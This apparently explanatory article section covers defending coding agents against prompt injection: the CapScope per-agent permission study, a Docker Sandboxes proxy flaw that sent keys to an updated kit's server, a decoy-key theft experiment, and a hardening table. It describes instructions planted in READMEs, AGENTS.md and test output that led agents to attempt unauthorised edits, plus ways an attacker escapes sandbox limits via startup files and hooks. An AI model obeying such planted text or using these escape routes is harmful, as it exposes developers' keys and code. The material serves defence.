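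A sandbox usually applies one set of limits to a whole task. Fixing a bug requires permission to edit source code, so an agent that follows an injected instruction can use that permission to plant a harmful change. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) addresses this with CapScope, which divides the permissions among several agents working on the same task.

CapScope uses a version of the capabilities that Hardy recommended in 1988. A capability is a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is a kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the action's details, such as whether a file is inside a particular folder. The capability covers a tool call if the call is of kind *e* and its details pass *φ*. The model still asks for a file by name, unlike in Hardy's design, and the harness stores the capabilities where the model can't change them.

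Suppose a developer asks for a repair to a login module whose tests are failing. CapScope handles the request as follows:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts what the task will need, such as reading the project, writing to the `src` folder and running the tests.
2. Ordinary code checks that prediction and turns it into a fixed ceiling for the whole task.
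3. A coordinating agent delegates the work and requests permissions for each new agent. The harness grants only what fits under the ceiling. One agent may read and run the tests, and another may write to `src`.
4. The harness keeps a separate list of capabilities for each agent's session. Before every tool call, it checks the list for the agent making the call and refuses the call if nothing on the list covers it.

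Suppose an attacker has altered a test so that its output includes an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. The agent running the tests reads the instruction and may try to follow it. The harness would block the edit because that agent has no write access, even though the task as a whole requires it.

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope on Pi, an open-source coding agent, and tested it on five small Python bugs. They planted instructions in five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment and the test output. The instructions asked for something that could be legitimate in another maintenance task, such as running one of the project's own tools. They tested each combination of bug and location three times under each of four permission systems, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the same model, Qwen3.5-flash, and divided the work in the same way.

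| Permission system | Attacks that took effect, out of 75 | Repairs completed, out of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for each task and shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered obvious dangers, such as password files, while the planted actions looked like normal work. The third row is the fairest comparison for CapScope because that policy was also tailored to the task before the agents read anything. Giving each agent its own permissions reduced successful attacks from 33 to three without reducing the number of repairs.

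Under CapScope, the model was still misled into attempting the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness stopped nearly all of those attempts. The three successful attacks all came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues write that such failures may occur because an agent receives broader permissions than its task requires, or because the planted text influences how the coordinating agent describes the task and which permissions it requests.

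CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the system with no limits, and its mean time was more than twice as long. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean; the median was 208 seconds. Part of the extra time came from agents repeating requests that the harness had refused. A person watching could have ended those attempts early or approved a missing permission, but the researchers had turned that option off. Of CapScope's seven failures, two occurred because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the code. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right fix but couldn't apply it, and the coordinating agent didn't pass it on. The remaining three runs produced working repairs but ran out of time.

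These are the only measurements here of how a permission system affects finished work, and they come from one model and five easy tasks. A large migration would probably need permissions that are harder to predict. CapScope's advantage also depends on dividing the work among agents. A single agent doing the whole repair would need all the permissions, so its results would probably be closer to the shared policy's.

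CapScope doesn't replace a sandbox. It limits which files the file-reading tool can open, but search commands can still read files outside those limits. It also doesn't check what the project's code does when an agent runs the tests. An operating-system sandbox would limit both the search commands and the code.

### Isolated code and an exposed key

Docker Sandboxes follows NVIDIA's advice to supply secrets from outside the sandbox. The developer stores a key on the host, and the agent receives only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to a service such as Anthropic's, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key. If an injected instruction makes the agent print its environment variables, the output contains the placeholder instead of the real key. NVIDIA's own OpenShell does something similar for requests to models.

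The proxy must be configured with the destinations allowed for each key. In Docker's product, that configuration can come from a kit, which packages the tools and settings for a sandbox. Docker promoted kits in August 2026 under the headline "Empty sandboxes break developer experience". A sandbox without the right tools is indeed hard to work in, but a third-party kit also brings an outsider's configuration into the product.

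Since version 0.43.0, released in September, Docker had asked developers to approve the service and the addresses that a third-party kit could use. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that Docker saved both but later checked only the service. Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs approved a kit that used Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that named a test server. The next time he created a sandbox, the proxy sent a dummy Anthropic key to that server without asking him to approve the new address.

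In this attack, the proxy, which is outside the sandbox, uses the developer's credential on behalf of whoever updated the kit, as Hardy's compiler used its own authority on behalf of a customer. No code has to escape from the virtual machine, and the agent never receives the key. Kennedy found that a new version of the kit could also add its own server to the permitted addresses, so restricting the network wouldn't have helped either.

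Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in version 0.55.0 on November 30. The official CVE record lists every earlier version back to 0.43.0 as affected. The Hacker News knew of no attacks. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that the proxy now enforces the approved addresses, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth logins. If an approval lists no addresses, the proxy treats it as missing.

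Kennedy and Docker both rated the flaw as medium severity on the newest scale, at 6.9 and 5.6 respectively. The difference depends partly on whether the score counts harm to the account behind a stolen key, which is most of what a developer stands to lose. Updating doesn't recover a key that an attacker already has. Docker's log recorded a connection that sent a key to an attacker as allowed, without mentioning the key, so anyone who used a third-party kit with an affected version should replace the credentials the kit could use.

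### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

A developer can also limit the damage by giving the agent a credential that has few permissions or expires soon. This helps even if the sandbox or the proxy fails. In April 2026, for example, Daytona, which provides sandboxes for running agents' code, told customers who had used its default setup to replace their API keys (Daytona, 2026).

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software images containing decoy keys to see what thieves would do with them. In the first round, bots used more than half of the Amazon cloud keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Thieves also emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Some keys in the second round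 had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model.

Short expiry times would have helped with only some of these thefts. Bots tried the Amazon keys so quickly that even a key with a one-hour lifetime would still have worked. But after testing the OpenAI keys, the thieves mostly left them alone for weeks, then emptied an account about a month after the last image appeared. The researchers suspect that someone resold the keys in between. Those keys would have been worthless by then if they had expired quickly. Narrow permissions protect a key from the moment it leaks. These decoys were in public registries that bots constantly search, so thieves may handle keys from a laptop differently.

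For a coding agent, a narrow credential might be a GitHub token that can change only one repository, or an API key used by only one sandbox. Someone who stole that API key couldn't use it to reach other projects' accounts, and the developer could replace it without interrupting other work. But developers have more credentials to manage, and tasks fail when a permission is missing.

A secret that is fetched only when the agent needs it can still be long-lived. Docker's proxy can get a key from a password manager and, by default, keep it for 55 minutes. That avoids storing another permanent copy, but a stolen key works until the service that issued it stops accepting it. Build services have a better option, in which a job proves its identity and receives a temporary credential, as with the trusted publishing that Nx and Cline adopted for npm.

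### Hardening one laptop

In a variation on the earlier example, the developer asks her agent to look at a stranger's bug report, but this time the agent has an open shell, can read her whole home folder and can contact any address. We assume that the injection succeeds and that no approval prompt stops the commands. Each row of the table adds one control to those in the rows above it.

| Control added | What the attacker can still do |
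|---|---|
| None | Steal any key in her home folder, control the machine remotely, delete her files, or install a program that starts later |
| Allow connections only to the package registry and the code host | Upload stolen keys to an account on the code host, delete files, or install a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access |
| Block writes outside the project | Upload stolen keys, or add a hook that the harness runs outside the sandbox |
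| Block writes to configuration files | Upload stolen keys, or change code that she will later run herself |
| Block reads outside the project | Upload the project's source code and any keys in the project or the agent's environment, or change its code |
| Keep keys outside the sandbox and give the agent a temporary token for one repository | Upload the source code, use the token until it expires, or change the project's code |
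| Put the editor and harness in a disposable virtual machine with its own copy of the project | Upload the source code, use the token until it expires, or hide a harmful change in code that she accepts |

The second row shows why NVIDIA treats its three controls as a set. A network restriction protects her keys only while the attacker's program stays inside the sandbox, and a program in her terminal's startup file would run outside it. Data can also still leave through the code host. An injected instruction can include the attacker's own login for that site, so limiting her token doesn't prevent an upload to the attacker's account. If the source code is secret, she could limit the agent to a proxy that accepts requests only for her own repository, or block the code host during the task and upload the finished work herself.

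Blocking reads outside the project probably gives a developer the most protection for the least trouble, because few bug fixes require her cloud keys or other projects. A disposable virtual machine takes more effort to set up and is somewhat inconvenient to replace. Neither measure detects harmful repairs, so she still has to read the changes before she accepts them. She should also first run the repaired program inside the virtual machine, where there is little to steal.
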